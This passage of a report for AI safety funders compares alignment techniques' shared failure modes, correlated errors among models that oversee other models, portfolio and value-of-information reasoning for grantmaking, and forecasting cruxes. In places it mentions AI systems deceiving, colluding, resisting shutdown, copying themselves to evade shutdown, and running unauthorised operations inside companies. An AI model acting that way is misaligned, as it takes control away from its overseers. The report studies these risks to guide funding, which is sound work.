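| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have a low safety tax and share almost all their failure modes, because they all build on how companies already train AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failure modes but have a high safety tax. Debate and representation engineering have a moderate safety tax, and each is strong where the other is weak.

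Dung and Mai infer three research priorities. The first is to develop the expensive techniques, especially Scientist AI, which they consider more tractable because it doesn't depend on people splitting up every task. Companies are unlikely to pay for these techniques if it means falling behind, so they suggest publicly funded projects and political action to make developers more willing to pay. The second is to find out whether debate works in practice and fits into current training, with representation engineering as an additional layer. The third is to study how safety training generalizes, since six of the seven techniques are vulnerable there.

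They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For instance, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely.

The text and table in Dung and Mai's paper are inconsistent in several places. The table shows iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. That would give it four failure modes instead of two and weaken the case for treating it as one of the most promising techniques. Even in the table, it has no fewer failure modes than representation engineering, which requires far fewer resources. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability as unclear, but the text classes it as a failure mode because a very capable system might develop goals anyway or manipulate people without having any. The closing discussion of representation engineering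 lists deception as a weakness but omits dangerous generalization, which the table and earlier analysis both include. Debate shares that weakness, so combining the two would not cover it. All these inconsistencies appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026.

The table also shows that representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair of techniques with no failure mode in common when every question mark counts as a weakness, though Dung and Mai don't draw this conclusion. A Scientist AI could in principle act as a guardrail for a conventional system that developers had modified with representation engineering. But if nobody accepts the safety tax, representation engineering is the only layer left.

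### How much the marks can support

The marks are judgements by two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. A "real chance" of failure could be 2 percent or 90 percent, so the number of marks in a technique's row doesn't measure how unreliable it is. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. A funder who thought collusion far-fetched and early deception likely would value debate much more than its five crosses suggest.

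Safeguards with a cross in the same column can also fail for different reasons. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all have a cross for capability. RLHF fails when AI becomes too capable for people to judge its answers, while the other two fail if AI improves so suddenly that the previous generation can't supervise the next. If AI became superhuman gradually, those two might still work after RLHF had failed, and adding them would be worth more than the table suggests.

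Dung and Mai limited the analysis to techniques that make the AI system itself safer. They left out evaluations and monitoring, which expert panels rank highest, but call them promising additions because they work so differently from those techniques. So a funder can't use the table to check whether the panels' favourites share weaknesses with one another. Some probably do, since safeguards that rely on reading a model's written reasoning, for example, would all weaken if models stopped writing it down.

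### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure shared errors directly by giving many AI models the same questions. The results matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

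*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), reports the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. This would weaken oversight by AI models just as people come to rely on it more, because a capable model's mistakes are harder for people to spot. Both studies are from 2025 and cover older models, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found shared errors in newer models from different companies that judge whether an AI agent's actions are safe.

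Adding more models may therefore help very little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by small models, and finds a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. The number of independent estimates to which *n* correlated ones are equivalent is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Thirty models are equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.66, independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. A funder who used such models to estimate the value of hundreds of interventions would gain little by averaging their answers.

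A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

### Redundant programs

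Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, where several teams separately write the same program and the computer uses the majority result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

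In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tested 48 programs on a million inputs, and two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even when agents from different companies had written them in different programming languages. Some other failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification that all the agents received.

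Voting still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting could not correct shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 224 programming problems. Combining three or five programs achieved only 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently. The figure was below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

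Using different methods may help more than using different models. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks an argument step by step with two AI judges that assess the argument as a whole. The three were about equally precise but made largely different errors, and together they caught 13 of the 15 errors. With so small a sample the result is only suggestive, but it supports funding a different kind of check instead of another model.

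None of these studies measures β for a safeguard against catastrophe, but they show that independence is a poor default assumption and that different brand names are weak evidence for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how independent AI checkers are, and measuring again after every model update, because an update can remove a difference between them.

### Companies, funders and assumptions

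Safeguards with nothing technical in common can still depend on the same institutions. Outside evaluations, third-party audits and incident reports all do well in expert surveys, but unless a law compels companies to take part, all three need their cooperation. Suppose each has an independent 20 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 10 percent chance that competition leads companies to stop cooperating, which would defeat all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 11 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if companies were certain to cooperate.

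| Programme | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| The three programmes | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth that also needs cooperation | 10.1% |
| Add one that needs no cooperation but fails 70% of the time | 7.5% |
| Halve the chance that companies stop cooperating | 5.8% |

The last row shows the value of working on the shared cause, for example by passing a law that requires access. Dung and Mai call for political action on the safety tax for the same reason. But safeguards that rely on such a law all depend on the regulator. Uuk and colleagues collected all their ratings under the assumption that the regulator is competent, and without a competent regulator, many of the measures could fail together.

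Safeguards can also depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected giving on Manifund's list of AI safety funders. If it changed its strategy or lost its money, organisations working on quite different problems could shrink at the same time. If it were mistaken about what matters, it could leave the same gap across much of the field. However, a large funder can see most of the field and pay for what is missing, which a hundred small donors might not manage. Other funders can reduce the risk by supporting work that Coefficient Giving has turned down for reasons they disagree with.

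Shared assumptions are harder to notice, because people who hold them rarely list them as risks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that any number of AI checkers will miss a flaw in a software specification if they all judge the program against that specification. Similarly, Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI improving without sudden large jumps, so one such jump could undermine safeguards that have nothing else in common.

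A funder can look for shared causes of failure without estimating any probabilities. The funder lists the problems that could make each proposal fail, including a company's refusal or a funder's withdrawal, then looks for problems that appear on many of the lists. A proposal that would still work despite those problems should rank higher than its own reliability suggests. Goel and colleagues propose that grantmakers also measure how similarly AI models behave after different safety treatments. They cite research on unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as an additional layer of protection, but it turned out to work much like training the model to refuse requests.

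## Should money be spread across interventions or concentrated?

Investors' reason for spreading their money mostly doesn't apply to preventing a catastrophe, so spreading money across AI safeguards needs a different justification. Many people who work on AI safety recommend that funders avoid relying on any one safeguard, which seems natural if safeguards can fail for shared reasons.

### What an investor minimizes

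The economist Harry Markowitz published the standard theory of portfolios in 1952. An investor picks an expected return, then looks for the mix of assets that gives this return with the smallest variance, a measure of how far results tend to stray from their average:

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ σᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of the money in asset *i*, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets *i* and *j*, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. When *i* and *j* are the same asset, σᵢⱼ is that asset's variance.

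Suppose two shares have expected returns of 8 percent and 6 percent, and each has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An investor who puts half the money in each can expect 7 percent, one point less than from the first share alone. If the two shares move independently, the standard deviation falls to about 14 points. If their correlation is 0.8, it falls only to about 19, so the investor gives up a point of expected return for a small reduction in risk.

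Investors accept lower returns for lower variance because money matters less to people the more of it they have. Someone with $500,000 saved for retirement would suffer more from losing $300,000 than they would benefit from gaining it.

The formula needs an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair. Investors estimate these from past prices. For the 208 proposals in the Peregrine report, a funder would need 21,944 numbers and has no price history from which to estimate them.

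### Variance and catastrophe

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argues that research teams should start from different assumptions, because nobody knows how advanced AI will work. Some teams assume that future systems will resemble present ones, which makes experiments on present systems useful. Others don't assume this, so they prefer theory. Teams can also differ on whether to specify directly what an AI system should do or have it learn from human feedback, and on whether AI will be one unified agent or many separate parts.

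On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Other advocates of spreading money borrow an argument from finance, that if a field puts everything into the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the whole field fails. But a funder who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in risk in exchange for lower variance. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. One programme is certain to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, and another has an even chance of lowering it by 0.2 points or by nothing. With either programme, the overall chance of catastrophe is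 4.9 percent. Giving up even 0.01 points of expected reduction to get the steadier programme would make the catastrophe more likely.

Krakovna argues for spreading money to make it more likely that at least some researchers are right, which is a reason that doesn't depend on variance. Whether spreading achieves this depends on how much each approach gains from extra money.

### Diminishing returns

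Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that only approach A can work and a 40 percent chance that only approach B can. A funder has two units of money and doesn't know which approach can work. One unit would give the workable approach a 50 percent chance of success. The best way to divide the money depends on what that chance would be with two units.

| Chance of success with one unit, then two | Both units on A | Both units on B | One unit on each |
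|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 70% | 42% | 28% | 50% |
| 50%, then 100% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 10%, then 70% | 42% | 28% | 10% |

In the top row, the second unit adds much less than the first. Spending both units on A gives 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, while splitting them gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50 percent. In the middle row, the second unit adds as much as the first, so the funder should put everything on A. The bottom row has increasing returns. An approach achieves little until it has both units, so splitting does far worse than concentrating.

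The funder should split the money when B's first unit adds more than A's second. With these probabilities, that happens when the second unit adds less than two thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6) as much as the first.

This result does not come from reducing variance. When an outcome either happens or doesn't, variance is highest at a 50 percent chance, so the best choice in the top row also has the highest variance. Variance would be zero if failure were certain.

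The same reasoning limits how far a funder should go to cover every assumption. The first unit spent on an approach that could work in only 2 percent of worlds would add one percentage point, whereas a second unit spent on A in the top row adds 12.

AI safety probably has both increasing and diminishing returns. A researcher working alone on a new problem has nobody to learn from, so the second and third researchers may add more than the first. Once a field is established, the best people and ideas already have funding. Some alignment work may be useful only if it is finished, as in the bottom row, so a field with little time should concentrate on the approach it thinks most promising. Nobody has measured these returns, but with about $1.85 billion of expected giving in 2026, the best-funded areas are more likely to have reached diminishing returns than they were when Krakovna wrote.

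Another argument for spreading money is that success needs several things at once, such as a technical solution and companies willing to use it. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance, and a unit of money adds 10 percentage points to either. Splitting two units gives a 9 percent chance of success (0.3 × 0.3), while spending both on one gives 8 percent (0.4 × 0.2). But this argument favors funding whichever factor is least likely, which doesn't always mean splitting the money. If companies are already 60 percent likely to use a solution, spending both units on finding one gives 24 percent, compared with 21 percent for splitting.

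A field can be diverse even if each researcher specializes in one area, but it won't be if they all pick the area they think is most important and mostly agree on which one that is.

### Small donors and other people's money

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money only for funders whose own grants are large enough to change which intervention is the best use of the next dollar. Suppose the next million dollars would remove 0.10 basis points of risk if spent on interpretability and 0.09 if spent on auditing, and each figure drops by 0.001 for every million that anyone adds to that area. A donor with $1 million should give it all to interpretability. A donor with $50 million should give interpretability the first $10 million, which makes the two returns equal, and then split the remaining $40 million evenly.

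The small donor's best choice therefore depends on what other funders do. If a large funder is about to add $20 million to interpretability, auditing becomes the better choice. A donor who copies the large funder's split would put half or more of the money into the worse option.

A donor giving a few hundred dollars can't justify the time it takes to check what others fund. Longview runs a pooled fund whose grantmakers do the checking. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $700 each.

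The objection to filling gaps is that other funders react. If a donor pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supported, Coefficient Giving can spend that money on its next choice, so the donor has in effect paid for the next choice instead. Several donors may also notice the same gap and overfill it. Funders can avoid this by talking to one another or by deciding in sequence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) waited for another programme, Lightspeed Grants, to settle its grant amounts, then took them into account so that applicants to both didn't get too much.

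### Donors who dislike risk

Some donors care about variance anyway, because they don't want their money to achieve nothing or do harm. In 2023, Rethink Priorities modelled what this attitude would mean for hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk, counting only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of the projects were equally likely to have some effect and would remove the same amount of risk if they succeeded, but one was more likely to do harm.

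| Project | Chance that an effect is good | Healthy years gained per $1,000, on average | With slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable project | 90% | 844 | still worth funding |
| Uncertain project | 55% | 422 | worse than doing nothing |
| Malaria bed nets | – | 19 | still worth funding |

A donor who cares only about the average outcome would value the uncertain project 22 times as much as bed nets, but a slightly risk-averse donor would rather do nothing than fund it. This difference is mainly an argument for reliable projects. It supports spreading money only because a donor who funds ten independent projects is less likely to achieve nothing.

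The objection is that this kind of risk aversion protects the donor's own record rather than the world. Suppose 100 donors each choose between a safe project that removes 0.1 basis points of risk and a risky one with a 10 percent chance of removing 2. If they all choose safe projects, they remove 10 basis points in total. If they all choose risky ones, and the projects succeed or fail independently, they remove 20 on average and have a 94 percent chance of beating the safe total, even though each donor has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

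Rethink Priorities also tested a milder attitude, under which a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe even if the catastrophe would never have happened. Under this attitude, projects that were very likely to lower the risk kept most of their appeal.

### Worldviews with budgets of their own

Coefficient Giving practises what it calls worldview diversification. It puts substantial money behind each set of values and assumptions it finds plausible, so it funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

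Spreading money across worldviews is meant to prevent one worldview from determining the whole budget. Suppose a funder gives a 10 percent chance to a worldview that counts all future generations, which makes an AI project worth 1,000 malaria projects. Even if the AI project is worthless on every other worldview, its expected value is 100 times that of a malaria project. A funder that calculates this way would never fund malaria work, even though it thinks the worldview behind that decision is probably wrong.

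Fixed budgets can leave every worldview worse off than if money could move between them. Suppose two worldviews each get $50 million a year. The first worldview's grants will do ten times as much good per dollar as usual this year, and the second's will do so next year. With fixed budgets, each worldview gets the equivalent of $550 million of ordinary grants over the two years. If the first had all the money this year and the second had it all next year, each would get the equivalent of $1 billion. The people who manage the budgets would have to agree to such trades and trust one another to keep them.

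Separate budgets also make less sense when people disagree about facts. If two people differ only on how likely AI is to pursue unintended goals, they can put their probabilities into a calculation like the one for A and B. They need separate budgets only if they can't agree on the probabilities or on a common scale of value.

### Keeping options open

A funder may support a less promising approach so that it still exists if circumstances change. Suppose a research team costs $2 million a year and would take years to rebuild if it closed. There is a 40 percent chance that in two years its approach will turn out to be the one that matters. If so, a team that is ready would remove 10 basis points of risk, while one that has to start again would remove 4. Keeping the team for two years would therefore cost $4 million and remove an expected 0.4 × 6, or 2.4, basis points. That is about $1.7 million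 per basis point, well below Sempere's median of $26.7 million.

Advocates of diversification often cite AI safety researchers' early focus on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward. They say the field concentrated on it too heavily and neglected the rest of deep learning, which then produced large language models. Companies now use reinforcement learning extensively to train those models, so abandoning it would also have been a mistake.

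But an option is worth paying for only if somebody will use it. If the funder in the example would change course in only half the cases where it should, the price doubles to $3.3 million per basis point. Keeping options open also costs more when returns increase with scale, because a dozen teams may each be large enough to survive but too small to finish anything.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses diminishing returns to divide real money, through a method it calls the S-process, short for simulation process. The main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

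Tallinn gives each of several evaluators, called recommenders, a share of the money. For every applicant, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant already has. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and sends each one's money to the applicant whose next dollar would do the most good by that recommender's curves. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the algorithm recalculates, until they settle on final versions.

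Suppose two recommenders have $300,000 each. Both think the first dollar given to a training programme is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. One also values an auditing group, starting at 6 points and falling to zero at $300,000. The other assigns those same values to a legal group. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice.

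| Method | Training programme | Auditing group | Legal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders take turns | $333,000 | $133,000 | $133,000 |
| Algorithm averages their curves | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

When the recommenders take turns, the training programme gets all the money until another dollar for it is worth only 6 points. The three groups then share the rest, and when the money runs out, another dollar for any of them would be worth 3.3 points by its supporters' estimates. Averaging the curves would move money away from the groups that only one recommender likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than those that everyone finds acceptable. This spreads money over more theories of what will help.

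The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the results for twelve recommenders and $34.3 million. Recommendations for MIRI totaled $1.6 million, 97 percent of which came from the three recommenders on one track. That year the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves, and it assigned about a tenth of the money but none to MIRI.

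As a result, the money went to many organisations within a narrow range of causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* lists 89 organisations, which received an average of about $386,000 each, and reports that 86 percent of the money went to AI.

A method that gives weight to the most enthusiastic recommender can also fund projects that others consider harmful. The fund marks a grant with an asterisk for every recommender who publicly disowns it, and in 2025 a recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had two. Disapproval reduces the amount only if it persuades the grant's supporters to redraw their curves.

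Under these curves, applicants can benefit from asking for more. In one earlier round, recommenders set the value of an applicant's first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and by default the software drew a straight line between them. Once an applicant had $100,000, its next dollar was valued at half as much as its first if it could use $200,000 in total, but at 90 percent as much if it could make a case for using $1 million.

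Falling curves also can't describe a project that achieves nothing until it reaches a minimum size. If a recommender honestly rates the first dollars as nearly worthless, the project will never get enough money to reach that size. The recommender therefore has to exaggerate the value of those dollars or persuade Tallinn directly. Persuading him can work because the rules still allow funders to make grants that the process didn't recommend.

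## When is it worth learning more before choosing?

A funder who doesn't know which of two approaches can work could split the money between them, or pay for research first and then choose. Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, calculates what that research would be worth. It compares the best choice the funder can make now with the choices they would make after learning more.

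### What an answer is worth

Suppose a funder has $100 million and two programmes to choose from. Programme A is certain to remove 10 basis points of risk. Programme B has a 25 percent chance of removing 30 basis points and otherwise achieves nothing. B removes 7.5 basis points in expectation, so a funder who has to choose now should pick A.

Suppose a study could reveal whether B will work. There is a 25 percent chance that B will work, in which case the funder picks B and removes 30 basis points. Otherwise the funder picks A and removes 10. The average is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10, or 15 basis points, 5 more than the funder can expect without the study. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). No study of B can be worth more than the EVPI, so calculating it is a quick way to rule out research that costs too much.

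Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not B works. It will be positive in 35 percent of cases (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), and B will then have a 57 percent chance of working, which makes it worth about 17 basis points. After a negative result, B's chance is only 8 percent, and the funder picks A. With the test, the funder removes 12.5 basis points on average, 2.5 more than without it. This gain is called the expected value of sample information.

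A test that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even a positive result would give the funder no reason to act differently. It would raise B's chance of working from 25 to 33 percent, making B worth exactly 10 basis points, the same as A.

Some studies answer only part of the question. Suppose B succeeds only if a new technique works, which has a 30 percent chance, and companies adopt it, which has a five in six chance. Finding out whether the technique works is worth 4.5 basis points. Finding out only about adoption is worth nothing, because even if adoption were certain, B would be worth 9 basis points and the funder would still pick A. Economists call the value of resolving one uncertainty among several the expected value of partial perfect information. Comparing this value across uncertainties shows which one to investigate first.

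A study's net benefit is its benefit minus its cost. If both programmes' effects are proportional to their budgets, a perfect study that uses $10 million of the $100 million budget leaves enough to remove 13.5 basis points, which is 3.5 more than choosing without the study would remove.

| What the funder learns | Basis points removed, on average | Value of the information | Most worth paying out of the $100 million |
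|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | – | – |
| Whether companies would adopt the technique | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| Result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 12.5 | 2.5 | $20 million |
| Whether the technique works | 14.5 | 4.5 | $31 million |
| Whether B works | 15 | 5 | $33 million |

Research also takes time. If there is a 40 percent chance that the danger arrives before the study is finished, making either programme too late, waiting for perfect information gives 0.6 × 15, or 9 basis points, so the funder would do better to pick A immediately. Waiting for perfect information makes sense only if the chance of being too late is below a third, and waiting for the 80 percent test only if it is below a fifth. Two funders who expect the danger at different times can therefore disagree about whether to commission a study even if they agree on what it would find.

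### Research on catastrophes, without a price on lives

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) adapted the method to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Analysts usually convert costs and benefits to a single scale, often money, which requires a price for each life saved. This is hard for a global catastrophe because published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity. The value of research would then depend almost entirely on which estimate the analyst picked.

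Barrett asks instead how much a funder could pay for research without getting less risk reduction per dollar than before:

value of research = cost of the best option before × (risk removed by the best option after ÷ risk removed by the best option before) − cost of the best option after

"Before" and "after" refer to the research, and the formula averages over everything the research might find. In the example, it gives $100 million × 15/10 − $100 million, or $50 million. The funder would spend $150 million in total and remove 15 basis points, which is $10 million per basis point, the same as A.

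The $50 million is higher than the $33 million in the table because Barrett sets budget limits aside, so paying for the study takes nothing from the programme. The rule also implicitly values each extra basis point at A's cost per basis point. A funder who could buy further risk reduction elsewhere for $7 million per basis point should pay at most $35 million for the 5 extra basis points.

Barrett illustrates the formula with two measures against asteroids, comets and nuclear war. One is a system to track asteroids and push them off course, costing $250 million a year for 30 years. The other is a stockpile of cheap food that would feed seven billion people for a year. The tracking system helps only against asteroids that astronomers can see well in advance, while the food could also help after a nuclear war or an impact by a dark comet.

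| | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Fall in the annual chance of catastrophe per $1 billion, counting nuclear war | 4 in 100 million | 10 in 100 million |
| The same, ignoring nuclear war | 4 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| Chance of being the better buy, counting nuclear war | 20% | 80% |
| The same, ignoring nuclear war | 99.9% | 0.1% |

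Perfect information would be worth $2 billion if the analysis includes nuclear war and $400 million if it doesn't. Barrett concludes that analysts should study several catastrophic risks together, since adding nuclear war changes both which option is most cost-effective and how much research is worth.

These sums are only illustrative. One step in the derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. This makes no difference when both programmes cost $100 million, but it can matter when the stockpile costs 240 times as much as the tracking system. On the usual definition of the value of information, research isn't worth paying for if the best option is expected to stay the same, although Barrett writes that it can be. The whole $400 million would therefore have to come from the one case in a thousand where the funder switches to a $1.8 trillion stockpile.

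For a list of hundreds of interventions, Barrett's most useful suggestion may be to start with rough ranges for every risk and intervention, then use the value of information to decide which estimates to improve. Most estimates would never need improving, because no plausible correction would change what gets funded.

### One trial, many patients

Health agencies face the same choice when a promising treatment has weak evidence. England's NICE, for example, can recommend a medicine for temporary use while researchers collect more data. To estimate the value of a trial, health economists calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) per patient, express it in money using the payer's cost-effectiveness threshold, and multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment could change.

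Suppose the EVPI is $50 per patient and doctors will treat 40,000 patients a year for five years. Perfect information would be worth $10 million if it were available today. If a trial takes two years, only 120,000 patients can benefit, which lowers the value to $6 million. A $3 million trial might then be worthwhile, but an $8 million trial could not be.

Research on AI safeguards can also inform more than one decision. If three funders each have $100 million to spend on either A or B, a perfect study is worth up to $100 million to them together, but none of them should pay more than $33 million for it alone. They may therefore fund too little research unless they share the cost.

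### Which questions would change forecasters' minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters discussed such risks for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much.

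In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view.

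The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would then estimate the risk to be.

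| Possible event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
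| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The figures are group medians, so those in a row don't always fit together arithmetically.

Learning the answer to the question about copying and evading shutdown would narrow the gap between the two sides the most, but only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average for the median pair of opponents. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the gap, because both groups expect the answer to be no, which would make the concerned more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged. The answers to six questions, including whether US economic growth would average 4 percent, would be uninformative to the median member of either group.

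By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited governments' and the public's response to AI rather than the discussions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of researchers who had worked with their opponents on other projects reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent said it was complicated.

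Part of the explanation is mathematical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1 percent. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a single question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often see the world differently, which makes it hard to compare their views using one shared list of questions.

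The evidence on the best crux is still incomplete. *Progress Report* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, concludes that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

### Conditional trees

The institute's other method, the conditional tree, starts with interviews. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The tree links such events in sequence and shows how each would raise or lower the chance of the next and of the final outcome.

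The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute screening each one, then about 20 minutes on each question that passed. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. They scored each question by the expected share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove. A question whose answer revealed whether extinction would happen would score 100 percent.

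Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than the best popular question, which scored 0.28 percent. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. But the highest score was only 6.3 percent, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. There were also only eight raters, so one person's strong opinion could lift a question to the top.

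Both projects call their measure "value of information", but it measures how much beliefs change, not how much decisions improve. In the example, B becomes the better choice once its chance of working exceeds a third. News that lowers the chance from 25 to 5 percent therefore changes beliefs a lot without affecting the choice, while news that raises it from 32 to 35 percent changes the choice. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity. For someone with that view, closing much of the gap between the two groups would have no practical value.

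### Disputed odds and late answers

EVPI depends on the probabilities that the funder starts with, which may be the very thing in dispute.

| Chance that B works | Best choice now | EVPI, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | A | 0.4 |
| 25% | A | 5 |
| 33% | either | 6.7 |
| 46% | B | 5.4 |
| 90% | B | 1 |

A funder who gives B a 2 percent chance and one who gives it 90 percent would choose opposite programmes, and neither would see much value in a study because each is nearly sure of the result. But if they pool their money and weight their views equally, they give B a 46 percent chance, and a study becomes worth 5.4 basis points. Research can therefore be worth more to a group than to any of its members when they are confident but disagree.

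The amount of evidence behind a probability also matters. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. A cheap study may change a 25 percent estimate a lot if the estimate reflects almost no evidence, but probably won't if it reflects years of experiments.

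Some evidence arrives only once the harm has begun. The most informative question in the conditional trees project was whether AI had already killed many people. Another high-scoring question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking or housing. Funders would learn a lot from such events but would prefer to act before them. Tests on weaker AI systems can provide earlier evidence, but only if those systems behave enough like the dangerous ones. In the example, tests that predict the stronger system's behaviour 60 percent of the time are worth nothing.

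### Pilot grants

A funder can often learn without holding back most of the money. Suppose the funder in the example will have another $100 million next year and face the same choice, but there is a 40 percent chance that it will be too late by then. Funding A both times removes an expected 10 + 0.6 × 10, or 16, basis points.

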